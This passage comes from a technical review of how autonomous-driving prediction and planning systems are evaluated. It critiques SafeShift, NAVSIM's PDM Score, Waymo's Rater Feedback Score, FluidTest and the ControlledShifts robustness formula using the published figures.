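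Time to collision is infinite unless two vehicles are on course to touch, so it misses close following at equal speeds and many conflicts at junctions. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* explains that a model that treats vehicles as points rarely predicts that both will reach a junction's crossing point at the same instant. Treating vehicles as areas, or calculating several possible futures, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In one of the 100-Car crashes, the difference in speed between the vehicles briefly shrank during the conflict, and several of the simple measures fell almost to zero even though the vehicles then crashed.

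SafeShift avoids some of these failures because it combines several measures and keeps the highest value of each, but Glasmacher and colleagues set its weights by judgement. Li, Zhong and colleagues instead learned weights for three measures from crash and near-crash sequences. The combination reached a specificity of 96.5% on the 100-Car data, while none of the three measures exceeded 84% alone. Li, Zhong and colleagues don't report how well it did on SHRP2, which would be a harder test for a fixed set of weights.

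They also trained a network only on physical comparisons, such as the rule that a smaller gap is more dangerous if everything else stays the same. Its specificity levelled off at about 61%, while a network that learned from the order of moments before real crashes and near-crashes reached 91%. A good score therefore depends on the relative importance of the features as well as on which direction is dangerous for each, and SafeShift's developers had no crashes from which to learn that importance.

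A good score may not need crash data, however. The generalised surrogate safety measure in the table is trained only on ordinary driving. It estimates how much space drivers normally leave in a given context and rates a gap as more dangerous the more unusually small it is. *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) reports a precision-recall area of 0.9 on 2,591 real crashes and near-crashes, where 1 would be perfect, and a median warning time of 2.6 seconds. This is the strongest published support for scoring danger from movement. But precision falls when danger is rarer, so a much larger share of the measure's alarms would be false in everyday recordings.

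### How much of SafeShift's result is built in

Stoler and colleagues had no crashes to test their score on, so they tested it against software failures. The MTR predictor's collision rate more than doubled on the fifth of scenes it scored as riskiest. Part of this increase comes from the score itself, which counts overlaps between recorded tracks as danger. Even the collision rate of a predictor that reproduced every recorded path perfectly would more than triple, from 0.005 to 0.017.

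Subtracting these recorded rates gives a rough correction. MTR's rate then rises from 0.039 to 0.083 instead of from 0.044 to 0.100, and A-VRNN's rises from 0.037 to 0.082. The recorded overlaps account for about a fifth of each predictor's rise, and both corrected rates still more than double.

A second part of the rise, which is harder to subtract, comes from the layout of the scenes. High-scoring scenes tend to have small gaps and crossing paths, so a forecasting error of a given size is more likely to make the predicted path overlap another road user's recorded track. This probably explains much of the rise, because MTR's average displacement error hardly changed between the two sets.

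Errors matter more where there is little room, and a safety test should reflect that. But any score that is higher in tight spaces would raise the collision rate in the same way, whether or not real crashes are more likely there. Researchers could measure this effect by adding random errors the same size as MTR's to the recorded paths and counting collisions in both sets. If the collision rate of these altered paths also doubled, the result would mostly reflect how much room the scenes have.

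The counterfactual probe adds little on this test. MTR's collision rate rose by 115% when the ranking used only recorded movements, compared with 127% for the full method. The other three versions of the score, which all use constant-speed paths, gave rises of 104 to 125%, so the gap between 115% and 127% is weak evidence that probing helps.

The test couldn't have shown much benefit from probing anyway, because the predictor only has to forecast the recorded version of each scene. SafeShift's claim to find hidden danger is therefore still untested. Its results do show that the score selects scenes with less room for error, and that predictors aren't accurate enough in those scenes to make up for the smaller margin.

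Navarro and colleagues tested more predictors in ControlledShifts and found that the average collision rate rose on the danger split but fell on the other two. An unfamiliar test set therefore doesn't always produce more collisions, and the danger score selects something that the other two splits don't.

The naive predictor's collision rate rose by only 8% on the danger split, but this is weak evidence that tight spaces alone don't explain the larger rises for the other predictors. Its best forecasts end about 11 metres from the recorded position on average, so a difference of a metre or two in the room around a car would hardly affect them. Navarro and colleagues don't report how often the recorded tracks collide in each set, so the correction used for SafeShift isn't possible here.

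The predictors' miss rates give less support to the danger score. A miss depends only on the distance between the forecasts and the target's own recorded path, so nearby traffic doesn't affect whether a given error counts as a miss. The average miss rate rose by 2% on the danger split, 26% on the bystander split and 9% on the road-layout split, so high-scoring scenes are not especially hard to forecast. Several systems fail more often in them, but mainly on the measure that has most in common with the score. All of these predictors were also trained on Waymo recordings, so a stronger test would include different kinds of planners trained on other data.

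### Thresholds that depend on the place

Even if a measure ranks situations correctly within one city, the threshold for danger may differ elsewhere. Canevaro and colleagues replayed human drivers' own paths through their new scenarios, most of which come from dense German traffic. The drivers scored about 90 out of 100 with the benchmark's loosened thresholds, but only 65 with nuPlan's default thresholds. Canevaro and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to safe manoeuvres being counted as violations. On a crowded street, for example, a driver may have to accept a shorter time to collision or briefly leave the lane to let someone pass.

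The score of 90 is high partly because the team had already discarded scenarios in which the recorded path failed. They also changed seven thresholds at once, so nobody can tell how much of the 25-point difference comes from the time-to-collision threshold. They lowered that threshold from 1 second to 0.5 seconds, and the human drivers still fell below it in 9% of scenarios.

These figures are a good reason not to apply the default limits unchanged in such streets, but they don't establish that the new limits are right. The main evidence that the drivers' manoeuvres were safe is that nobody crashed within 18 seconds, and most reckless driving wouldn't cause a crash in that time either. Looser limits can also hide real faults, because a planner may now go up to 3 metres outside the drivable area before it breaks the rule, compared with 0.3 metres under the default.

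The scoring toolkit from Navarro and colleagues adapts more thoroughly to local conditions because it recalibrates its caps and weights for each dataset. Behaviour that is common locally therefore counts as normal. If drivers in one city usually follow half a second behind the car ahead, recalibration lowers the danger score for short headways. That is reasonable if they rarely crash, but if they crash often, the toolkit is lowering the score of the behaviour that causes the crashes.

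Researchers can't distinguish these two cases from recordings of movement alone, but they can with local crash records. The hard-braking results suggest that the distinction matters, since the same increase in braking was associated with a much larger increase in crashes in Virginia than in California. Until someone has checked scenario scores against crash records in this way, it is safer to recalibrate them only for selecting scenes within one dataset. For comparisons between places, researchers should report physical values, such as seconds and metres per second squared, against fixed limits. Percentile splits can't replace these, because every dataset has a riskiest 15%, even if none of its scenes are dangerous.

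### An experiment that could settle the question

SafeShift's score needs a test on real crashes, with its weights fixed in advance. Researchers could take crashes from a study like SHRP2 and a random sample of ordinary driving, including queues and firm braking. They would end each crash recording before anyone brakes or swerves and leave out the feature that counts overlapping tracks, so that the crash itself can't raise the score. They would then count how many crash recordings score higher than 80% of the ordinary ones.

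If the score were unrelated to danger, about 20% of the crash recordings would score above the cutoff. With 180 crashes, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, so 30% would be clear evidence that the score is related to danger. A result close to 20% would mean that SafeShift's held-out scenes are no more dangerous than the rest, however often predicted trajectories collide in them.

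The probe needs a different experiment because it is meant to find danger in recordings where nothing happened. Researchers could average the probe's scores for uneventful drives on each stretch of road and compare them with police-reported crashes there, as Li, Shahane and colleagues did for hard braking. If the probe finds hidden danger, stretches with higher probe scores should have more crashes than others with the same traffic volume and the same scores from recorded movements. If they don't, the probe is probably just marking places where drivers routinely have to react, such as the end of a queue at a red light. Repeating the comparison with the same weights in a second country would also show whether the score needs local recalibration.

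## Do performance metrics pick out dangerous driving?

Suppose a car is travelling in the middle lane of a three-lane road. Another car is alongside in the left lane, and the right lane is empty. The driver stays in lane. Given the same scene, two planners drift sideways at half a metre per second, one to the left and the other to the right. After four seconds each is 2 metres from the recorded path, and its average displacement error, measured once a second, is 1.25 metres. But if the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the cars 1.9 metres wide, the gap between the two cars is only 1.6 metres, so the planner that drifts left hits the car alongside. The other makes an unnecessary lane change into empty space.

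Even a test set of dangerous scenes is of little use if the metric gives these two paths the same score. Researchers have proposed several replacements for displacement error, but have mostly checked them against other metrics, not real crashes.

### Low error and good driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained a varied set of networks to steer in CARLA from camera images. They measured each network's steering error on recorded drives and then let it drive. Two networks with the same error could drive very differently, and one with a very low error could drive terribly. One reason is that averaging does not distinguish steering errors that cancel out from errors that persist until the car leaves the road.

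Codevilla and colleagues got a closer match with driving performance by adding images from cameras that faced 30 degrees to either side, and by counting clear mistakes, such as steering left instead of going straight. These measures did less well on harder driving. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that two of them had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with CARLA's Driving Score, both worse than final displacement error. A new measure that weights errors by the model's uncertainty reached 0.69.

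*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten et al., 2023) found that on nuPlan, the planners that best forecast the human driver's path tended to drive worse. The table gives some of the planners' scores out of 100.

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, recorded traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 38 | 76 | 77 |
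| PDM-Open | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Open receives only the centre line of its route and its own recent movement, with no information about other road users, yet it had the best open-loop score of all the planners tested. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that Canevaro and colleagues later tested in new cities, simulates 15 simple paths and chooses the best one.

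PDM-Hybrid keeps PDM-Closed's plan for the first two seconds and uses a network to adjust the rest. nuPlan's simulated vehicle acts only on the first two seconds of a plan, so the adjustment doesn't change how the vehicle drives, but it raises the open-loop score from 42 to 84.

Displacement error is more informative for comparing similar models. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work at Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together as models within one family grew larger. The relationship did not hold between families.

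### NAVSIM's PDM Score

NAVSIM keeps the real camera images of an open-loop test but scores what a plan would lead to, not its distance from the human's path. As *NAVSIM* (2024) explains, the planner sees one recorded moment and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simple simulation moves the vehicle along that path while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. The result is the PDM Score:

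score = *N* × *D* × (5*T* + 5*P* + 2*C*) / 12.

As in nuPlan's formula, condition *N* falls to 0 if the planner causes a collision with another road user, and condition *D* falls to 0 if it leaves the drivable area. *T*, *P* and *C* stand for time to collision, progress and comfort. The formula measures progress against PDM-Closed rather than the human driver. In the opening example, the path to the left scores 0, and the path to the right can score 1 if it is smooth and keeps up its speed.

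To check the PDM Score, the NAVSIM team ran 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners in nuPlan. For every type of planner, the PDM Score correlated better with nuPlan's closed-loop score than nuPlan's displacement-based score did. This was partly expected because the PDM Score is a faster version of nuPlan's closed-loop formula. The result is good evidence that one four-second plan can stand in for a longer simulation, but both scores miss any danger that the formula leaves out. Neither score penalizes a planner for running a stop sign or red light, or for being hit from behind.

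The best planners also score near the top of the scale on the NAVSIM test. The human drivers' paths score 94.8 out of 100, and *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports 94.6 for its planner, DrivoR.

### A second stage with rendered images

A single plan can't show whether a planner recovers from its own mistakes. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, therefore added a second stage, which they released as NAVSIM v2. They reconstruct each scene in three dimensions and render in advance what the cameras would show from other positions, up to 2 metres to either side of where the human driver was after four seconds. The planner plans first from the real images and then from the rendered ones. The views nearest to the end of its first plan count most, so a planner that drifted 2 metres to the right is scored mainly on how it continues from about there.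 The final score is the product of the two stages' scores. Other vehicles now react to the planner, and the formula now includes traffic lights and lane keeping.

Cao and colleagues compared this method with nuPlan's closed-loop score for 83 planners. A linear fit accounted for 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for a single stage. The method also needs about 13 plans per scenario, compared with 80 in closed loop. However, these planners received exact positions instead of images, so the comparison doesn't test the rendering. Cao and colleagues also left out the traffic-light and lane-keeping parts because nuPlan's closed-loop test doesn't support them.

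A separate experiment tested the rendering. A camera-based planner scored 62.3 on real images, 61.0 on rendered images from the same positions and 44.2 on rendered images from displaced positions. The drop therefore came mostly from being off course rather than from the rendering. DrivoR scored 54.5 on the new benchmark's hard scenes, so the second version again leaves room to tell good planners apart. The score ignores any violation that the human driver also committed, which removes false alarms but can hide real faults. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the score predicts driving on real roads.

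### NAVSIM against another simulator

Wang and colleagues compared original PDM Scores with results on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short closed-loop routes in CARLA. This check is more independent because Bench2Drive uses a different simulator and scoring formula. For eight systems with results on both benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.90. For seven systems with published displacement errors, the correlation between displacement error and driving performance was not statistically significant. The table shows the five systems with the highest PDM Scores.

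| System | PDM Score | Collision part | Progress part | Bench2Drive Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |

Among the parts of the PDM Score, progress had the highest correlation with the Driving Score (0.83) and collisions had the lowest (0.45). The Driving Score depends heavily on finishing the route, so a strong correlation with progress is expected. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for collisions, so there was little variation to correlate with anything. With only eight systems, a measured correlation of 0.45 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9. These results therefore don't show that the collision part is a poor measure of collisions.

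SafeDrive had the best collision score but came fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but their data don't fit that explanation well. SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both beat it on Bench2Drive. They also say that the version of the Driving Score in this comparison doesn't deduct points for slow driving, which is reported separately. Small errors that build up over a route, or differences between the versions of SafeDrive tested on each benchmark, could explain the result equally well.

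### Waymo's Rater Feedback Score

A formula like NAVSIM's needs the position of every object, which is hard to get in some of the rarest events. A flock of birds, for example, has no fixed outline to track. The formula also penalizes leaving the road, which may be the right response to an emergency. Xu and colleagues therefore relied on people's judgement for WOD-E2E, their dataset of 4,021 rare events.

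At the critical moment of each scene, a model generates up to 64 possible paths, and software narrows these down to about a dozen. A trained rater picks three, at least one of them good, and marks each out of 10. The rater takes off 2 points for each safety, legal or reaction-time fault, and 1 point for needless braking or poor progress. A planner's path then earns points according to how close it comes to a rated path:

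points = *r* × 0.1^max(*e* − 1, 0).

Here *r* is the rater's mark and *e* is the planner's distance from the rated path divided by the permitted distance. At normal speeds, the permitted distance after three seconds is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres along the road. After five seconds it is 1.8 and 7.2 metres. The planner's score is the best result from the three rated paths, averaged over the two times, with a minimum of 4.

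Suppose a rater gave 10 to the path that stays in lane in the opening example. The two planners are 1.5 metres off that path after three seconds, which earns 10 × 0.1^0.5 = 3.2 points, and 2.5 metres off after five, which earns 4.1. The average is below 4, so both planners get the minimum of 4. If they drift half as fast, they are 0.75 and 1.25 metres off, within the permitted distance, and both get 10, even though the one drifting left is now 35 centimetres from the neighbouring car. If a rater had also given a low mark to a path drifting left, the score would be the same, because only the best result counts.

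Xu and colleagues checked the Rater Feedback Score by giving a model advantages that should help it drive. The model's score rose from 7.14 to 7.22 after training on rare events, to 7.30 with more cameras and to 7.39 when it could sample several answers. They expected this order, but the experiment didn't measure collisions. Across 19 entries to the public leaderboard, lower displacement error correlated only weakly with a better rating. So the score measures something different from displacement error, though not necessarily safety.

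### FluidTest

In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) think people judge more reliably when they compare two paths than when they score one. In their method, FluidTest, released in June 2026, annotators see a planner's path together with the recorded one, called the expert path. They answer yes, no or not sure to whether the planner's path adds a threat that the expert path doesn't have.

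Three AI agents then identify the threat. The first proposes candidates from a list of 32 that Sun and colleagues drew from California's driver handbook, ranging from running a red light to hesitating during a merge. The second checks each candidate against a decision graph, a fixed series of questions about the evidence. The third reviews the result, and people decide any unresolved cases.

Sun and colleagues applied this to 151 of the 479 validation scenarios in WOD-E2E. They left out scenes where the future was obviously uncertain, the expert held a constant speed or the cameras were badly calibrated. They tested their own reconstruction of Poutine, a planner based on a vision-language model; RAP, a more conventional end-to-end planner; and VMA, which they developed themselves.

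| | Poutine | VMA | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average displacement error over 5 s | 2.44 m | 2.46 m | 2.62 m |
| Paths with any added threat | 65% | 53% | 51% |
| Collision threats | 17% | 16% | 9% |
| Priority threats, such as failing to yield | 10% | 7% | 12% |
| Poor driving quality | 33% | 28% | 29% |

Poutine had the lowest displacement error but also the most threats. High ratings didn't rule out threats either. When Sun and colleagues divided the scenarios into ten groups by Rater Feedback Score, 40% of the paths in the top group added a threat.

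In one scene with a score of 10, the expert waited at an intersection for the whole five seconds while RAP's path crept forward into crossing traffic. A Waymo rater had given full marks to a path that did the same, so the two groups of people disagreed about this scene. The formula was clearly at fault in another scene, where VMA headed for the edge of the road during a left turn but stayed within the permitted distance of a good path.

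### How far the FluidTest results can be trusted

The headline figures overstate the danger because the largest group of threats concerns driving quality, such as blocking traffic, changing lanes pointlessly and driving inefficiently. Some of these can cause accidents, but many are just poor driving. Without this group, about 32% of Poutine's paths and 22 to 25% of RAP's still contain threats. That is a high rate for strong planners, even in scenes chosen for their difficulty.

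The headline threat rates also probably cover only 123 of the 151 scenarios. In a separate comparison, Sun and colleagues count 80 scenarios with threats for Poutine and 63 for RAP. These counts match the headline rates of 65% and 51% if the total is 123, but are only 53% and 42% of 151. The other 28 scenarios may be those that the annotators couldn't judge. With 123 scenarios, each rate has a margin of error of 8 or 9 percentage points. The difference between Poutine and RAP is probably real, since Poutine alone had a threat in 34 scenarios and RAP alone in only 17. The two-point difference between RAP and VMA is too small to show which has the lower rate. The 40% in the top group is also uncertain, because ten equal groups would have only about 15 scenarios each.

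Using the expert path as the reference gives annotators useful context, since the expert may have slowed down for something barely visible. But the recorded path has no added threats by definition, so FluidTest can't measure the gap between planners and human drivers. A second human driver in the same scenes would have done some things differently, and annotators might have called some of those differences threats. The expert isn't always human, because some WOD-E2E recordings come from autonomous driving. A planner also passes if it copies something dangerous that the expert did.

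Three of the researchers labelled Poutine's paths and agreed in 79% of cases. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.71. Two annotators from outside the project were less consistent, but they had less training. Two of the researchers also became consistent only after studying more examples. So people can learn to apply this standard, but their agreement isn't evidence that the standard matches crash risk.

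Automated labelling is less well established. Two general-purpose models did little better than chance at judging whether a path added a threat. Models that Sun and colleagues trained for the task were right in 79 to 83% of cases. After the team removed cases on which annotators disagreed, one model got everything right and another reached 92.9%. Removing those cases makes the task much easier, and the test was probably tiny, since 92.9% matches 13 right answers out of 14. People reviewed the final scores in the table, so this weakness matters mainly for using FluidTest on a larger scale.

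### Do planners share the same hard cases?

Sun and colleagues also argue that a reliable metric should identify the same scenes as hard for different planners. FluidTest seems to do best by this standard. The hard scenes it identified for Poutine and RAP overlapped by 73%, compared with 56% for the worst tenth of scenes by displacement error and 25% for the worst tenth by Rater Feedback Score. On NAVSIM, the scenes in which different planners scored 0 overlapped by only 17 to 44%.

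But the shared scenes make up 73% of RAP's hard cases and 57.5% of Poutine's. FluidTest also marks about half of all scenes as hard, and large sets overlap more by chance. The last column of the next table gives the expected number of shared scenes if each planner's hard cases were picked at random from the 151.

| How the hard cases were chosen | Poutine | RAP | Shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
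| Worst 10% by displacement error | 16 | 16 | 9 | 1.7 |
| Worst 10% by Rater Feedback Score | 16 | 16 | 4 | 1.7 |
| Worst 50% by displacement error | 76 | 76 | 46 | 38 |
| Worst 50% by Rater Feedback Score | 76 | 76 | 53 | 38 |
| Added threat in FluidTest | 80 | 63 | 46 | 33 |

When the sets are similar in size, FluidTest has no clear advantage over the Rater Feedback Score. If only 123 scenarios had usable labels, chance alone would give about 41 shared cases, close to the 46 found.

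The standard itself is also doubtful. A scenario score should be the same for every planner, but a performance metric has to detect the faults of a particular planner. If Poutine fails to yield to cyclists and RAP cuts corners, the hard cases a good metric identifies should differ between them.

### Judging a predictor by its effect on the vehicle

A predictor affects safety only through the planner that uses its forecasts. Da, Isele and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, connected three predictors in turn to the same planner and ran it in 9,059 scenarios from nuScenes. They combined collisions, comfort and travel time into one measure of driving performance. Their score for a predictor is

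score = *p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × ADE,

where *p* is a network's estimate of the probability that the scene is critical, and *G* measures how widely the forecasts spread. On a quiet motorway, *p* is low and accuracy counts most. At a busy junction, *p* is high and the predictor gains by covering more of the things that others might do.

Da and colleagues' score had a correlation of between 0.18 and 0.27 with driving performance. The score is an improvement on displacement error, where lower errors were associated with worse driving. But a correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in performance, and for collisions alone the figure is below 3%.

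These correlations also compare scenes rather than predictors, so a score can correlate with driving performance and still rank a worse predictor above a better one. For example, fast traffic produces larger errors in metres and may also let the vehicle finish its route sooner. Large errors would then correlate with good performance without either causing the other.

The measure of spread, *G*, also has a problem. It is roughly the spread of the forecasts in their longest direction multiplied by the spread at right angles to it. If a predictor is unsure whether an oncoming car will brake, its forecasts might spread over 5 metres along the lane but only 0.1 metres across it, giving a *G* of 0.5. Forecasts that scatter by 1 metre in every direction have a *G* of 1, although a driver waiting to turn left would learn more from the first set. In Da and colleagues' results, *G* alone correlated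 with driving performance at about 0.6 for one predictor and about −0.6 for the other two.

### A test with known outcomes

For now, each metric supports a limited claim. A fall in displacement error suggests that a new version of the same model has improved. A PDM Score of 0 usually means that a plan would hit something or leave the road if other road users moved as recorded. A low Rater Feedback Score marks a path unlike any that the raters approved. FluidTest gives engineers a list of suspect paths with reasons they can check. Running the same planner with each predictor and counting collisions is a safer way to choose between predictors. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends combining at least one test on real recordings with one in reactive closed-loop simulation.

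None of this shows which metric best identifies dangerous driving. The crash recordings that could test SafeShift's score could also test these metrics. Researchers would again stop each recording before anyone reacts, then use every metric to score two plans for the next second or two, both ending before the impact. One plan would follow the path that led to the crash, and the other a path that would have avoided it. Researchers wouldn't tell any human raters which was which. A good safety metric would give the better score to the path that avoids the crash in nearly every case.

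Displacement error would necessarily fail this test, because the path that led to the crash is the recorded path and so has zero error. FluidTest would need a different reference path for the same reason. Testing whole planners would take data that only companies have. A company that has run several versions of its software on real roads could check whether the versions with better scores also needed fewer emergency interventions per mile on similar routes.

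## Should robustness mean a high score or a small drop?

Researchers who agree on the test scenes and the metric can still disagree about which system is more robust. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compare two imaginary image classifiers. The first correctly classifies 80% of familiar images and 75% of shifted ones, and the second 90% and 76%. They call the first more robust because its accuracy drops by 5 points rather than 14, but anyone choosing one to use would pick the second, which is more accurate on both kinds of image.

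The case for ranking by results under shift is that a pedestrian's safety depends on how a car drives on the road they are crossing, however well it drives elsewhere. The case for ranking by the drop is that no test can include every unfamiliar situation. A large drop suggests that part of the familiar score came from memorised places or objects, so developers should trust ordinary test results less. The case for a combined number is mainly practical. Few readers can compare five predictors on five metrics and three tests, and developers can't quote only their best figures if everyone reports the same total.

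### Small drops from low scores

Fail2Drive, the benchmark of paired familiar and shifted routes, shows how much the rankings can differ. The table gives the harmonic mean of Driving Score and Success Rate that Gerstenecker and colleagues measured for each learned model.

| Model | Familiar routes | Shifted routes | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | 80.8 | 67.5 | 16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 86.4 | 64.8 | 25.0% |
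| SimLingo | 80.9 | 62.2 | 23.1% |
| HiP-AD | 72.4 | 61.5 | 15.1% |
| Orion | 52.5 | 48.5 | 7.7% |
| UniAD | 41.2 | 33.9 | 17.6% |
| TCP | 30.3 | 27.5 | 9.1% |

Orion and TCP have the smallest drops but are among the worst at driving. TCP's Driving Score fell by only 0.8%, from 24.7 to 24.5, because it was already low. On the routes with unfamiliar obstacles to steer around, TCP's harmonic mean fell by 1.4%, to 6.2 out of 100.

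The drop in score is more useful for comparing PlanT 2.0 with TransFuser++, which both drive well on familiar routes. PlanT 2.0 scored almost 6 points higher than TransFuser++ on those routes but nearly 3 points lower on the shifted routes, so its lead depended on the familiar conditions.

The percentage change also depends on whether it is measured on successes or failures. BridgeDrive's Success Rate fell from 95% to 75%, a relative drop of 21%, and TCP's fell from 39.1% to 31.4%, or 20%, so the two look about equally robust. But BridgeDrive's failures rose fivefold, from 5% to 25% of routes, while TCP's rose by only 13%, from 60.9% to 68.6%. By that measure BridgeDrive looks far less robust, although it still fails much less often than TCP.

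### When the two tests differ in difficulty

A drop may reflect harder scenes as well as unfamiliar ones, as with SafeShift's danger split. Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (*Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, 2025) trained predictors on Argoverse 2 and tested them on Waymo data, then did the reverse. They first gave both datasets the same format, with five seconds of history and 4.1 seconds to forecast. The table gives the average displacement error of their own predictor, EP-Q, when limited to one forecast.

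| Trained on | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | 1.16 m | 1.14 m |
| Waymo | 1.46 m | 0.82 m |

Each row gives the usual measure of the drop, which is the percentage change in error on unfamiliar data. By this measure, the predictor trained on Argoverse 2 seems perfectly robust because its error fell by 2%, while the one trained on Waymo seems fragile because its error rose by 78%.

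Comparing the two predictors on the same scenes, by reading down the columns, gives a different result. On the Waymo test, training on Argoverse 2 instead of Waymo raised the error by 39%, from 0.82 to 1.14 metres. On the Argoverse 2 test, training on Waymo instead of Argoverse 2 raised it by only 26%. So the predictor trained on Argoverse 2, which had seemed perfectly robust, had the larger gap to one trained on the same dataset as the test. The Waymo training set was more than twice as large, which may explain part of this. Yao and colleagues also suspect that the Waymo forecasts were easier, because the longer history may already have contained the difficult manoeuvres.

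### The ControlledShifts score

In ControlledShifts, Navarro and colleagues combine level and drop in one formula. They start with a ratio for each metric:

ratio = reference's error / predictor's error.

All five metrics measure some kind of error, so a ratio above 1 means the predictor beats the reference. For each metric, this ratio is calculated on the familiar scenes and on the held-out scenes, and the two are combined as a geometric mean, √(familiar ratio × held-out ratio). The average of these means over the five metrics is the score for one benchmark, and the average over the three shifted benchmarks is the overall score.

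The choice of reference determines what the score means. For "quality", the reference is the naive predictor, whose only input is the ego vehicle's past movement. For "stability", it is a predictor of the same type as the one being scored, but trained and tested on a random split. The next table shows the quality of Wayformer on EgoSafeShift, the benchmark that holds out the most dangerous scenes. Each cell is the naive predictor's error divided by Wayformer's.

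| Metric | Familiar scenes | Held-out scenes | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final error with confidence penalty | 11.480 / 2.592 = 4.43 | 11.810 / 2.847 = 4.15 | 4.29 |
| Final displacement error | 10.961 / 2.113 = 5.19 | 11.294 / 2.356 = 4.79 | 4.99 |
| Average displacement error | 3.672 / 0.828 = 4.43 | 3.965 / 0.904 = 4.39 | 4.41 |
| Miss rate | 0.643 / 0.374 = 1.72 | 0.687 / 0.378 = 1.82 | 1.77 |
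| Collision rate | 0.049 / 0.052 = 0.94 | 0.053 / 0.066 = 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Average | | | 3.26 |

Wayformer has a higher collision rate than the naive predictor, by 6% on the familiar scenes and 25% on the dangerous ones, even though its score of 3.26 suggests that it is about three times as good. The collision rate has little effect on the total because three of the five terms measure displacement, and the naive predictor is so inaccurate that those terms are large. Although the benchmark is meant to test safety, Wayformer would rank first however high its collision rate, because even with a collision term of zero it would score 3.09, compared with 2.36 for the next best predictor.

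Navarro and colleagues report the collision results separately. They note that Wayformer, SceneTransformer and MTR all do worse on collisions than the naive predictor, and that relative degradation alone can mislead. For example, AutoBot's collision rate rose by 45% on the dangerous scenes, more than any other predictor's, but only to 0.032, less than half the rate of the other three transformer-based predictors.

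### What the stability score measures

On EgoSafeShift, Wayformer's final displacement error was 11% higher on the held-out scenes than on the familiar ones, and its collision rate was 27% higher, even though its stability of 1.03 seems to mean that the shift did it no harm.

Wayformer's collision rates show how this can happen. On the random split, the rate was 0.060 on the tuning data and 0.061 on the test data. On EgoSafeShift, it was 0.052 on the familiar scenes, which no longer include the most dangerous ones, and 0.066 on the held-out scenes. Dividing the random-split rates by the EgoSafeShift rates gives 1.15 for the familiar scenes and 0.92 for the held-out scenes, with a geometric mean of 1.03. The gain on the easier familiar scenes more than cancelled the loss on the dangerous ones, so stability can be 1 even when there is a large drop. Reporting only the held-out ratio of 0.92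 would at least show the loss.

Averaging the published scores over the three benchmarks gives the overall rankings.

| Predictor | Quality | Rank | Stability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 1 | 0.95 | 4 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 2 | 0.84 | 5 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 3 | 0.99 | 2 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 4 | 0.97 | 3 |
| Naive | 1.00 | 5 | 1.03 | 1 |

The quality and stability rankings are nearly opposite, which Navarro and colleagues take as evidence that the two measures capture different aspects of robustness. That may well be true, but the rankings are nearly opposite only if we include the Environments benchmark, which holds out simple, mostly straight roads. Without it, Wayformer and MTR take the top two places in both rankings, the naive predictor falls from first to fourth in stability, and the rank correlation between quality and stability rises from −0.8 to 0.6.

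The naive predictor's result on Environments looks like an accident of training. The familiar and held-out parts of every benchmark add up to the same 45,000 scenarios, so a predictor's average error over all of them should be similar whichever split it was trained on. But the naive predictor's final displacement error averages about 8.0 metres on Environments and 10.6 on the random split. This predictor gets no information about the road, so leaving simple roads out of its training data is unlikely to have reduced its error by a quarter.

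Each predictor was trained only once per benchmark. A single training run can't separate the effect of the shift from luck in training, although Navarro and colleagues write that training once makes all the differences attributable to the shift. Gerstenecker and colleagues averaged three runs of the same trained model on Fail2Drive, which doesn't measure luck in training either. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training three times for forecasts of things like air quality and wind power. The best-scoring models stayed the same, although the exact rankings could change.

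### Choosing a reference and averaging unlike metrics

A ranking shouldn't depend on an arbitrary choice of reference model, but under the ControlledShifts formula it can. On EgoSafeShift, AutoBot scores 1.17 and looks 17% better when MTR is the reference, while MTR scores 1.19 and looks 19% better when AutoBot is the reference.

The two conclusions contradict each other because AutoBot has less than half of MTR's collision rate but more than 2.5 times its average displacement error. In an ordinary average of ratios, being twice as good on one metric (a ratio of 2) outweighs being twice as bad on another (a ratio of ½). The average of the two is 1.25, while their geometric mean is 1. Taking the geometric mean over the five metrics as well gives 1.00 whichever predictor is the reference, so AutoBot and MTR are tied.

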